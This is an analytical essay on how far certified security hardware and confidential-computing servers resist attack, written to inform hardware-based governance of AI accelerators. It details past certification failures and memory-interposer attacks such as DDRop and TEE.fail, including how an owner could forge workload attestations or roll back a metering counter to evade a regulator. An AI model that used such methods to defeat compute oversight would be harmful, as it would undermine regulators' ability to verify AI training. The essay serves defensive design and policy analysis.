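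A product or the threats to it may change before its certificate expires. Under the December 2025 amendment, the certification body can handle a vendor's minor change, such as an edit to the manual, as maintenance. A change is minor if it doesn't harm the assurance the certificate expresses. A major change requires a new evaluation. The amendment lists correcting an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so a vendor who fixes a dangerous flaw may have to go back to the laboratory.

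If the product stays the same but attacks on it improve, the certification body can have it reassessed. If the product passes, its certificate is confirmed or replaced with one that expires later. If it fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. The chip in the example could lose its AVA_VAN.5 certificate this way. However, the amendment says only that a change in threats "could" require a reassessment. The scoring method doesn't automatically lower a certificate when a company starts renting out an instrument, so a certificate can remain valid after its rating is out of date.

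A certificate's number contains the year of the first certificate, and the certification body keeps that year when it issues a new certificate after a review. A chip certified in 2026 and successfully reassessed in 2030 would have the same year in its number as a chip not reviewed since 2026, so the number doesn't show when the last review took place.

A regulator should therefore ask when the laboratory last attacked the product and which version of the scoring method it used. A new version applies only to certifications, reassessments and re-evaluations that begin after it takes effect, so two valid certificates at the same level may have been issued under different versions. If a certification body withdraws a certificate, the accelerators already sold will still run, and the regulator will have to decide whether their owners may keep using them.

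## What happened to certified devices

Laboratories have certified security hardware since the 1990s, long enough to see how certified products fared after they went on sale. Five well-known failures show where evaluations go wrong. They don't reliably show how often this happens, because certified products make the news only when they break.

### Payment terminals

In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a study of two card terminals widely used in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Visa had approved both under rules meant to ensure that capturing PINs would cost an attacker at least $25,000 per terminal. The researchers captured PINs with cheap parts and basic technical skills. After a short time alone with the terminal, which any dishonest shopkeeper has, an attacker could collect customers' PINs and enough card data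 to make counterfeit cards.

Most of the terminals' sensors worked as intended, but the PIN travelled unencrypted between terminal and card over a connection that the sensors did not fully protect. British banks had issued cheaper cards that could not handle an encrypted PIN, so the terminals' designers were not solely to blame. A laboratory that tested each sensor separately would have found little wrong. The licence accelerator could fail similarly if a well-protected block checked the licence and then sent the result to the rest of the board over an exposed wire.

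The significance of the terminals' evaluation was also unclear. The banks' trade association called them "Common Criteria Evaluated", which implies certification, but Britain's certification body had certified neither. A laboratory had examined them for the industry, and the results were secret.

### IBM's coprocessor

Petrie and Aarne mention in a footnote to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an older IBM cryptographic coprocessor was broken. The best-documented case is the IBM 4758, the level 4 device whose hardware Anderson's team could not break.

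Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, two members of the Cambridge group, showed in 2001 that an insider could copy a bank's keys out of the device without opening it. The insider needed one of the permissions that bank staff normally hold, about twenty minutes' access, an electronics kit costing just under $1,000 and two days of computing. With such keys, a thief could work out customers' PINs.

The certificate covered the hardware, but the flaws were in a banking program that most customers ran on it. *Tamper Resistance* reports that the program inherited most of them from older devices it had to stay compatible with. Visa also occasionally required new operations to support new features of its payment network, and these operations introduced weaknesses into every bank's modules. Anderson adds that most rival products were worse. Many banks now buy an expensive certified module to comply with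 the rules, then protect it from attack with other access controls. Some firms sell firewalls for this purpose.

IBM's certificate was accurate and has proved a good guide to the hardware's physical protection, but a buyer who took it to mean that the keys were safe would have been badly wrong. Like IBM's device, an accelerator's licence block would accept commands from the computer around it, and the accelerator's owner could keep trying commands indefinitely.

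### Weak keys in certified chips

The German company Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, passports and computers. In 2017 a group led by researchers at Masaryk University found that Infineon's software library generated RSA keys in too regular a way, so an outsider could calculate a private key from the public one. They called the flaw ROCA, after the title of their paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017). The affected chips had FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates, some at EAL5 or above, and the library had been in use since at least 2012.

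An attacker did not need to touch the device. The researchers estimated that renting enough computers to break one key would cost at most about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key, a common length, and less than $100 for a 1,024-bit key. Estonia suspended the digital certificates on roughly 760,000 identity cards.

Generating RSA keys is slow on a small chip, so Infineon used a shortcut. The company kept the method secret, but the certified products included the library, so the laboratories had good reason to examine it. Their technical reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell why they accepted it. The Brno group, also outsiders, found its first clue in an earlier study, when its members collected more than 60 million keys from 22 software libraries and 16 types of smartcard and noticed that they could often tell which product had made a key. Anderson describes a cruder example of the same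 problem, a card that produced the same key every time a tester told it to generate a new one.

A flaw like ROCA in the licence accelerator would put every attestation key at risk, because the authority has to hold each device's public key. Anyone who obtained the authority's list could start computing the private keys from it, and the devices' seals and sensors would not prevent this.

### Eighty evaluations

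A trusted platform module, or TPM, keeps a computer's keys in a separate chip or in protected firmware. For *TPM-FAIL*, disclosed in 2019 and published in 2020, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues measured how long TPMs took to sign a message. On an STMicroelectronics chip with a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+, the time depended slightly on secret numbers, and fewer than 40,000 measurements were enough to recover the private key. Recovering the key from Intel's firmware TPM took about 1,300 measurements and less than two minutes. The researchers also recovered a server's private key over a network by timing 45,000 connections. The attack needed no equipment other than a computer.

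Paul Kocher had published timing attacks in 1996, and the requirements for the certified chip covered them. The laboratory therefore had to consider timing, and it either did not measure it closely enough or did not recognise what its measurements showed.

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab reported the same kind of mistake in Infineon's library, this time in a different signature method from the one ROCA affected. The method's running time depended on a secret. Roche called the flaw EUCLEAK and demonstrated it on the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to log in. To make a working copy of the device, an attacker had to open it, record its emissions for a few minutes with roughly $11,000 worth of equipment, and analyse the recordings later. By Roche's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the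 highest Common Criteria levels.

Suppose each of those evaluations had an independent 10 percent chance of finding it. The chance that all 80 would miss it is

0.9⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 4,600. For 80 misses in a row to be as likely as not, each evaluation could have had a chance of only about 0.9 percent. That would be a dismal record, but the evaluations were almost certainly not independent. Infineon reused the library from chip to chip, and a laboratory has little reason to start afresh on software that another evaluation has already accepted. The 80 evaluations may have included only a handful of serious attempts to attack this part of the library. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a long list of certificates for related products as a long list of tests.

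heise online's *EUCLEAK* stresses that the attack also takes customised software and technical talent, which makes it less likely in practice. That was more reassuring before others had repeated it. As Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, reports, a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks, with equipment it had partly built itself. The team knew what to look for, which is most of the work.

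The BSI, which had certified many of the affected products, issued new certificates for three Infineon TPMs with corrected software. It said that the German identity card was not vulnerable. When heise online asked how users of other products would find out, a spokesperson said that manufacturers inform their own customers if necessary, and that some products can receive updates while others may need "risk management". A regulator that relies on a chip inside an accelerator it did not buy is not a customer of any of these manufacturers, so it might be among the last to hear about a vulnerability.

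### Where the evaluations failed

An evaluation can fail to predict a break for four different reasons, and better testing would help with only one of them.

| Cause | Examples | Would better testing have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness was outside the claim | IBM's banking program; the smartcard whose certificate covered only its operating system | No, the claim was too narrow |
| The weakness was inside the claim and the laboratory missed it | ROCA, TPM-Fail, EUCLEAK, and largely the payment terminals | Yes |
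| Somebody invented a new technique | Differential power analysis in 1998; automated reading of stored data in 2016 | Hardly |
| The surrounding system failed | Theft of SIM card keys; forged signatures on documents | No, the product itself held |

The payment terminals are hard to classify because the banks' choice of card contributed to the failure. But a terminal meant to protect PINs should protect them with the cards people actually use, and an evaluator who followed the PIN from the keypad to the card would have found the weakness.

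New techniques can't have helped much in most of the five cases, although the possibility of new attacks is why some engineers refuse to call a chip secure. The attacks on the terminals and the IBM device used ordinary methods, and timing analysis was more than twenty years old when TPM-Fail appeared. ROCA depended on an improved mathematical method, but the odd pattern in the keys was visible without it. This is mildly encouraging, because oversights are easier to reduce than attacks nobody foresaw.

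The record understates the danger, though, because a new attack technique affects a whole generation of chips and is rarely reported as the failure of one certified product. Differential power analysis delayed the smartcard industry for a couple of years. In 2016 Franck Courbon, Sergei Skorobogatov and Chris Woods found a way to read out the whole permanent memory of a typical security chip, with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits. Steve Weingart, who designed the 4758, had predicted this in 2000. In 2001 Anderson advised the chipmaker Actel on a design with countermeasures against every attack its engineers knew about, but some years later Skorobogatov read the encryption keys out of the finished chip using a light detector sold to amateur astronomers.

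The largest failures can occur in the system surrounding a device. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the British intelligence agency GCHQ broke into the systems that the card maker Gemalto used to load keys into SIM cards, and copied millions of cards' keys without having to attack any of the cards. An accelerator's manufacturer could avoid this by having each chip generate its own key pair and release only the public key, but this would slow production and make the keys depend on the chip's random number generator.

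Certified signature devices, whose signatures many European countries accept in place of handwritten ones, have a different weakness. The device signs whatever the computer sends it, and other software later checks the result. Researchers in Germany produced a document, apparently signed by Amazon, that promised its holder a refund of one trillion dollars. They fooled 21 of 22 document viewers and 6 of 8 online checking services. Attestation can fail in similar ways, even if the key is well protected. The key can sign a false statement if the part of the accelerator that measures the firmware reports a wrong measurement, and the authority can be fooled if its software fails to check the signature properly.

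### Products that did not make the news

Testing whether certificates predict anything requires looking at ordinary products too. *sec-certs* (2023) used software to read the documents of thousands of products certified under the Common Criteria and match the products with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. Some certification requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is evidence that evaluation has some value, or at least that manufacturers who submit to more of it make better products.

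It is hard to conclude from the correlation between higher assurance levels and fewer recorded vulnerabilities that certification makes devices more secure. Smartcard chips tend to have high assurance levels and small programs, while operating systems have lower levels and millions of lines of code, so smartcards would have fewer recorded vulnerabilities even without the laboratories' work. Researchers also examine operating systems every day, whereas studying a smartcard takes instruments and often a non-disclosure agreement, so its flaws are less likely to reach a public database. A fairer test would compare similar products with different certificates. It would not separate the effect of the manufacturer's care from that of the laboratory's, but this may not matter to a regulator who only wants to choose between two accelerators.

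The database is also poorly suited to this purpose because it counts reported flaws, most of them in software. A rating of attack potential is meant to estimate how many months a specialist would need to get a key out of a chip, which the database doesn't record.

Devices certified at the highest level have a good record. According to Petrie and Aarne, the level 4 modules from IBM and Private Machines had no published break as of April 2025. Anderson writes in *Tamper Resistance* that the best modules in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack, and that people defeat them only through insecure software or insecure equipment around them. This agrees with what happened to the 4758. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably get into the best enclosures now available, though they say the cost per device is difficult to estimate.

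The security of smartcards has changed more over time, as the three editions of Anderson's textbook show. In 2001 he knew of no technology that would make a smartcard resist a skilled and determined attacker. By the second edition, in 2007, an attacker could expect a year's delay and costs of over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. In 2019, while preparing the third, he suspected that the cost of cloning a card would fall into the tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps into the thousands. Tools for inspecting chips had kept improving, while card makers still used older manufacturing processes. The findings of a study of certified smartcards would therefore depend on the decade it covered.

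Some consumer products have resisted attack for years without relying on a certificate. Sony's PlayStation 2, from 2000, checked that memory cards and other accessories were genuine. Companies that wanted to sell cheaper accessories needed several years and millions of dollars to get around the check. Sony had kept the protocol very simple to leave little room for mistakes, and had hidden its circuit inside a large graphics chip. Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in 2013, and for about ten years nobody published a way to play pirated games on it.

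Both companies were protecting their own income. Sony subsidised the console and earned the money back on games and accessories, so every successful copy cost it a sale. A chipmaker that enforces a government's licence rule has no such stake. Its customers would rather not have the rule, and it might lose nothing if they evaded it. Anderson expects vendors of security chips to spend only what they need to pass certification. The PlayStation is therefore better evidence that a large chip can resist attack than that an accelerator will.

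### What an unbroken device shows

Huang warns that nobody should take the lack of a known exploit as a sign of strong security. How weak the evidence is depends on how likely it is that somebody would have found a weakness and published it. Call this chance *d*. Suppose a regulator starts out thinking that a device is as likely to be weak as strong, and that a strong device never has a published break. If years go by without one, the probability that the device is weak is

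(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

| Chance that a weak device would have had a published break (*d*) | Probability that an unbroken device is weak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |

The regulator learns almost nothing from a lack of reported attacks when few people have looked for them, since the probability that the device can be broken falls only from 50 to 49 percent. It learns much more if a thorough public search finds none.

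For level 4 modules, *d* is probably low. Tens of thousands of hardware security modules of all levels are in use, compared with billions of smartcards, and many of them are in the guarded data centres of a few cloud companies. Few researchers can buy one to take apart. The 4758 is an exception because IBM documented it well and Anderson's group spent five years on it. But that work shows only that the device could resist a good university team, and a state laboratory that could break into it would not have published a paper about it.

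Successful attacks can stay secret. In March 2016 the director of the FBI said that the bureau could not get into the iPhone of a gunman from San Bernardino without Apple's help. The FBI then paid an outside company that had an unpublished method. Anyone judging the phone by its published record would have thought it secure. By August, Skorobogatov had a working attack of his own.

People also need a reason to attack. The first large users of smartcards were mobile phone networks, and Anderson points out that breaking his own SIM card would only have let him charge calls to himself. The cards looked secure until pay television gave people a reason to break similar ones. AI accelerators may be in a similar position, since their owners now have little reason to defeat secure boot on a chip that already does everything they want. If a government used secure boot to enforce a licence, the earlier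 years without a published attack would be very weak evidence of security, because few people had a motive to attack it then.

The Xbox One may also have benefited from hobbyists having less reason to attack it. Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, so hobbyists didn't need to break into the rest of the system to do that.

### The RP2350 challenge

A manufacturer can raise *d* by inviting people to attack its product. Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small, cheap computers, did this with the RP2350, a microcontroller (a simple computer on one chip) launched in August 2024. The company's *Security through transparency* mentions that the chip was also in the badges at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, so thousands of potential attackers received one.

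Raspberry Pi's rules required contestants to get past the signed boot process, run unsigned code and read a secret stored in the chip's one-time programmable memory. The owner of a licence accelerator would want to do much the same, since unsigned code could remove the licence check and the secret corresponds to the attestation key.

Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to hack its RP2350 chip within a month. Nobody succeeded, and the company then doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of December, according to *Raspberry Pi Doubles the RP2350 Security Bug Bounty Prize to $20,000*.

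In January 2025 Raspberry Pi announced four winners of its RP2350 hacking challenge. It was so impressed that it paid each of them the full $20,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced*. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired, also got past the protection, outside the competition. Halfacree's *Raspberry Pi Announces the Winners of Its RP2350 Capture the Flag Contest* counts five separate vulnerabilities.

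A one-month test would have found no exploitable weaknesses in a chip that had at least five. Contestants needed a few more months, and perhaps a larger prize, to find them. One month of an open contest isn't directly comparable with the three person-months that ENISA expects for a demanding smartcard evaluation, since the number of contestants and their hours are unknown. But the example should make a regulator wary of any test whose length depended on the budget.

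The results also contained information that a certificate wouldn't have. A certificate for the RP2350 would have stated a level, and if the laboratory had found the weaknesses, Raspberry Pi might have fixed them without telling anyone else. Instead, outsiders learned which parts of the chip had failed, and the company planned changes for later versions. The security company IOActive had read the secret directly from the chip's antifuses, tiny connections that the manufacturer makes permanently to store data. A supplier had once advertised chips with this kind of memory as virtually impossible to reverse engineer. IOActive's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* says that the same approach should work on other systems that keep secrets in antifuses, and that organisations using them should "immediately reassess their security posture".

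IOActive read the stored bits but did not change them, so for the licence accelerator this result matters only for fuses that hold secrets. Petrie's suggestion of recording used licences in fuses would still work, because the owner gains nothing by reading that record. An attestation key stored in the same way would be at risk, though the attacker would have to prepare and examine each chip individually.

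Contests also have weaknesses. Contestants try whatever interests them, whereas a laboratory has to work through a catalogue of known attacks, including the tedious ones. If nobody wins, the organiser can't say how many people tried or how good they were. Raspberry Pi later ran a second contest, on an encryption program it had hardened against side-channel attacks. Nobody had won when *RP2350 hacking challenge 2*, subtitled "No one's beaten us, yet", announced that the deadline had been extended. Nobody had won the first contest at its halfway point either.

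Such a contest would also be harder to hold for AI accelerators. An RP2350 costs about a dollar, so a contestant can ruin fifty of them for far less than the $20,000 prize. A single accelerator costs more than the prize. The manufacturer would have to supply chips that it did not expect to get back, and offer a prize large enough to compete with what a smuggler would pay for the same method. The contest could probably still attract university groups and security companies. State laboratories would stay away, so a contest without a winner would be little evidence that the chip could resist them.

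## How far current AI servers resist physical attack

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four ways to defeat the memory protection of servers that hold AI accelerators, using equipment that cost between about $50 and $1,000. All four attacked confidential computing, which several governance proposals would use to check what a chip has been doing. None changed anything inside an accelerator.

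### From a secret in the processor to a distant customer

Confidential computing aims to stop the owner of a cloud computer from reading or altering the software a customer runs on it. On Intel and AMD servers, that software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks access by the hypervisor, the operator's program that manages all the virtual machines on a server. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. An older Intel feature, SGX, protects individual programs, and TDX still depends on it for attestation.

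Before sending any data, the customer wants evidence that the protection is on and that the right software is running. On an Intel server this evidence is a chain of signatures, which *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) and Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe in part:

1. Each processor derives a certification key from its own secrets, and Intel issues a certificate for that key.
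2. An Intel program protected by SGX uses the certification key to vouch for an attestation key, which belongs to a second Intel program.
3. When a virtual machine starts, Intel's firmware records a fingerprint of its initial contents, called the launch measurement. On request, the second program signs a statement containing this fingerprint.
4. The customer checks the signatures back to Intel and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.

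As with any attestation, a copied key or a false fingerprint would leave every signature valid.

According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell GPUs have their own secure boot and a root of trust that verifies a key fused into the chip. But the GPU's confidential mode also requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. The customer's program runs on that processor in a confidential virtual machine, which exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. The customer needs attestations from both the processor and the GPU, because the GPU's attestation alone is no evidence that the software sending it work is protected. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the two together.

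### What the vendors exclude

Intel introduced SGX in 2015, on processors for PCs, partly to protect programs from someone eavesdropping on the connection between processor and memory. Intel claims much less for the server versions. In its reply to two of the recent attacks, it writes that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Intel says it won't list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because it stated this limit in 2021.

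AMD intends SEV-SNP to prevent physical attacks on servers that are switched off, but not those on a running server's memory. Singh's slides for a developers' conference list "offline" physical attacks, such as reading what remains in memory after the power goes off, among those SEV-SNP should prevent. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no countermeasures against attacks on running memory because they are out of scope. Even for attacks that are in scope, AMD (2020) asks readers to treat each feature it describes as a goal, not a guarantee.

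Nvidia claims some physical protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that newer systems can encrypt the link between processor and GPU to guard it against physical attacks. They don't discuss certifications in their paper. The H100's level 2 FIPS 140-3 validation requires only tamper evidence, and it doesn't cover the Intel or AMD processor next to the GPU, or the server's memory.

Outside reviews are also limited. Google examined version 1.5 of TDX but could not see the source code of one component, and left out attacks that reveal which parts of memory a program uses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's system, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and "difficult to inspect".

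These exclusions reflect what customers pay for. AMD has announced a family of embedded chips for buyers such as defence and finance companies, with a second piece of silicon bonded to the back to detect physical attacks. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD warns that tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof.

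### Four attacks on server memory

In each of the four attacks, researchers put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and one of its memory modules. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the Battering RAM team works, reports the cost of Battering RAM, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports the cost of WireTap. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent attack. Current servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

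| Attack | Physical access needed | Cost of equipment | Products affected | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Mainly integrity: the attacker can alter or replay protected data |
| WireTap (2025) | Access to the server | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Confidentiality, including an attestation key |
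| TEE.fail (2025) | Access to the server | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Confidentiality, including the keys behind Intel's attestation |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit to install the board | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Freshness: the processor accepts old data as current. On TDX, also the truth of the launch measurement |

The attackers also need control of the server's software, which its owner already has. The prices leave out development and skilled labour, which must have cost far more than the parts. But someone repeating an attack pays only a little of that, and the DDRop team has published its circuit designs and firmware. If an expert could learn the attack from those files within a week and repeat it on another server within another week, using public information and standard equipment, it would score 18 points under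 ENISA's method for smartcards. A high rating for resistance requires attacks to score at least 31. If a proficient person could do the same, the attack would score 13, too low for the hardware to get any rating.

Specialists had expected such attacks to be expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) estimated that the equipment would cost about $170,000, a figure that Chuang and colleagues call vastly too high. They built their own version for about $1,000 with second-hand instruments, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

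DDRop gave its inventors full control of a protected virtual machine on Intel's TDX, but its impact on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues also got around Nvidia's protection. They used an extracted Intel key to forge an Intel attestation, combined it with a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer, and presented that computer's GPU as their own. They could then run AI workloads without any protection while passing the check, and they did not need to extract the GPU's own secret.

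### Encrypted, but perhaps out of date

Encryption hides data, but the processor must also be able to check that the data it reads back from memory is the latest version. De Meulemeester and colleagues call this missing guarantee freshness, and compare the memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates.

Suppose a regulator's metering program runs in a confidential virtual machine and keeps its count of operations in the server's memory. The count is 900 on Monday and 5,000 by Friday. The owner can't read either number or write a new one. But if the owner can put Monday's encrypted value back in the same memory location, the processor will decrypt it as 900 and continue counting from there. Petrie's fuses for used licences address the same problem.

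*TME-Box* (2024) explains that in an optional Intel mode, the processor computes a short authentication code for every 64 bytes of memory, so it can detect if someone has altered them. It can't detect if someone restores old data together with its old code, a gap that *SecScale* (2024) describes in Intel's server version of SGX.

The older SGX for PCs closed this gap with a counter for each block of memory. The processor raises the counter at every write and includes it in the block's authentication code, so an old block no longer matches. But the chip cannot hold all the counters, and an attacker could restore old counters in memory as easily as old data. SGX therefore arranges the counters in an integrity tree, in which each layer protects the one below and the top layer is small enough to stay inside the processor.

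The tree takes up memory. Assume, for illustration, that each counter takes 8 bytes and each block has 64. The lowest layer then takes an eighth of the protected memory, the next layer an eighth of that, and so on:

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7.

| Protected memory | Lowest layer of counters | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| 512 MB | 64 MB | about 73 MB |
| 1 TB | 128 GB | about 146 GB |

The share is the same in both rows, but losing 146 GB of server memory is expensive. The tree for a terabyte also has three or four more layers, since it covers 2,048 times as much memory and each layer is an eighth the size of the one below. A read may require the processor to check every layer that isn't already on the chip, which slows programs down. The authentication codes also take up space. Real designs vary in counter size and in how much of the tree they keep on the chip, so these numbers illustrate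 the problem rather than the overhead of a particular product.

Intel's engineers faced this choice when they moved SGX from PCs to servers. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021) lists the tree's storage needs and its effect on speed as obstacles, and describes a trade-off between performance and security. Chuang and colleagues report that the weaker encryption raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. An AI server needs the larger amount, so the decision made sense for customers who trusted the building's physical security.

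Encrypting without counters that change also lets an eavesdropper recognise repeated values, because the same data at the same address always looks the same in encrypted form. WireTap and TEE.fail both relied on this.

Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the encryption engine in current processors, so restoring the check will require new hardware. Even a processor with a full integrity tree would send memory addresses unencrypted, and these can reveal something about what a program is doing.

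### Who guards the data centre

The vendors respond to all four attacks by saying that someone trustworthy should guard the server. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected, and adds that operators can identify the machines they control. Rezabek et al. (2026) describe the result as customers relying on the cloud company to keep the hardware intact, but not to keep customer data secret.

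For most cloud customers this is a fair answer. A large cloud company has guards and contracts, and would risk its reputation and all of its business by fitting interposers to spy on one client. De Meulemeester and colleagues list attackers who might still get in, including dishonest technicians, someone who tampers with a server during delivery, and a government that compels access.

Vendors do not ignore every physical attack that their threat models exclude. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company corrected a flaw that required physical access, even though it was outside the threat model. Unlike the flaws that vendors have left unfixed, this one could be fixed with new firmware.

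Guards also don't protect against an operator who attacks with software. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which let a server's operator forge AMD attestations without opening the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it worked every time. AMD treated this one as a vulnerability and issued updates. In September, *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack with a similar result.

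In compute governance, whether the vendors' answer works depends on who owns the building. If an AI developer rents accelerators from an independent cloud company, the developer can't bring in a circuit board to attack them. The regulator can then rely on the cloud company's guards, as long as the company wouldn't help a very large customer cheat. If the developer owns the data centre, or a state runs its own under a treaty, the guards work for the party being checked. A stronger fence around such a building makes matters worse, because the attacker is already inside and the fence keeps inspectors out.

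Some blockchain networks have let anyone contribute a server, wherever it was located, as long as it passed attestation. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could profit undetected on BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month, and extracted the master key of another network, Secret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, quotes the WireTap researchers' advice to stop admitting arbitrary participants as trusted nodes.

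Several networks are moving to lists of approved processors in known secure places, or to checks that a server is in a recognised cloud. A regulator could likewise accept attestations only from listed machines in buildings that a third party guards. A location check based on signal delay would not be enough, because it can show roughly where a machine is but not who is allowed to open it.

### What a forged statement is worth

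For workload attestation, DDRop is the most troubling of the four. Its inventors started their own virtual machine and gave it the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and the server then issued a valid report for it. An owner could do this to pass off a forbidden training run as an approved safety test. Intel's stronger integrity mode would not prevent this. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, that mode stops an attacker from accessing other people's virtual machines. This addresses cloud customers' concerns, but a regulator is concerned with what owners do with their own virtual machines.

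Such attacks also scale better than Ansari's argument about states suggests. Suppose a developer has 10,000 accelerators, eight to a server, and the regulator keeps a register of all 1,250 servers so that the developer can't use one copied key for every machine. The WireTap team needed less than 45 minutes to extract a signing key from an older server. If newer servers took as long, extracting all the keys would take about 940 hours, or less than five weeks for five technicians. They could reuse the same equipment and would not have to destroy any chips.

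An inspector might find little evidence after an attack. A DDRop board has to be in the server while the attack runs, so a surprise visit could reveal it. But someone who has extracted a key can remove the board and keep signing false statements. Seals on the server case would be of little use, because owners often have an innocent reason to open it, such as installing new memory modules.

The four attacks produced false statements or exposed data in the server's main memory. They didn't load unsigned firmware onto a GPU or alter its circuits, so they don't show that anyone can change how an accelerator works. An H100's memory is in the same package as its processor, with no socket where an interposer could go. If the licence accelerator kept its allowance counter and licence check on its own chip, an owner who could carry out all four attacks would still need a licence to run it.

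The chip itself has not been shown to be strong. *TEE Chip Attacks*, a note written for blockchain developers, found no published price for an invasive attack on such a processor. Its figure of around a million dollars is a guess based on the cost of a focused ion beam and a team of experts, whereas the $159 figure is a measurement. The note also cites a survey which found that no existing design for confidential computing defends against this kind of attacker. Fault injection might be much cheaper than editing the circuit or reading out its keys.

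How much these four attacks damage a governance proposal depends on where it keeps its secrets and records. A metering program in the server's main memory is exposed, as is any report that an Intel or AMD processor signs about a workload. A location check that uses only the GPU's fused key is not exposed to these attacks, and neither is a licence check on the accelerator die. A flexHEG would have the same weakness as today's servers if its guarantee processor used ordinary memory modules outside the protective enclosure, so its designers need to fit the memory inside the enclosure or give the processor its own freshness check.

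## Building tamper protection for AI accelerators

An enclosure around the whole server, with sensors that erase its keys when they detect tampering, might have stopped the researchers who attacked server memory. An enclosure around only the accelerator chip would not have helped, because the memory modules would have been outside it. A designer therefore has to decide what goes inside the enclosure before choosing sensors.

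### Where to draw the boundary

Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries ranging from a single chip to a whole data centre. The options in between are the board that carries one accelerator, the tray (a flat drawer with several accelerators) and the rack (a cabinet full of trays). Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 72 Blackwell accelerators, four to a tray.

A larger enclosure contains more parts that can fail. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 accelerators, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or roughly 20 a year for every 100 accelerators. Faulty hardware caused most of the unexpected ones. If one in twenty interruptions required someone to open the enclosure, about 1 percent of accelerators would need a repair each year. The table uses this 1 percent figure as an illustration.

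| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Repairs | What deployment requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die (the silicon itself) or board | 1 | 1% of enclosures a year | The chipmaker's help for a die, or a separate design for each type of board |
| Tray | 4 | 4% of enclosures a year | A box that fits the server |
| Rack | 72 | 52% of enclosures a year | A box in a standard size |
| Data centre | 100,000 | About three a day | Guards, cameras and seals around an existing building |

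Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open an enclosure once it is closed. A sealed rack would then need spare accelerators, because failed ones couldn't be replaced. With 78 accelerators instead of 72, and the same 1 percent failure rate, a rack has about a 3 percent chance of dropping below 72 working units within four years. The six spares add 8 percent to the number of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the acceptable extra cost of a flexHEG is 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent if regulations demanded it and 20 percent with high-level support. Sealed racks would therefore need high-level support. The network also has to work around failed units, which is fairly easy in an NVL72, where central switches connect the accelerators, but harder in the grids that Google uses for its own AI chips.

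An enclosure's size also affects the price of an attack. If breaking into an enclosure cost $500,000 whatever its size, reaching the 2,048 accelerators that DeepSeek used would cost about $1 billion if each had its own enclosure, but only $14.5 million if they were in 29 enclosed racks. A rack might cost more to break into than a board, but it would have to cost 72 times as much for the totals to match. A rack's larger surface also has more places for a flaw. A boundary at the chip exposes much less to an attacker, and Petrie and Aarne expect that reaching the logic inside would take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam.

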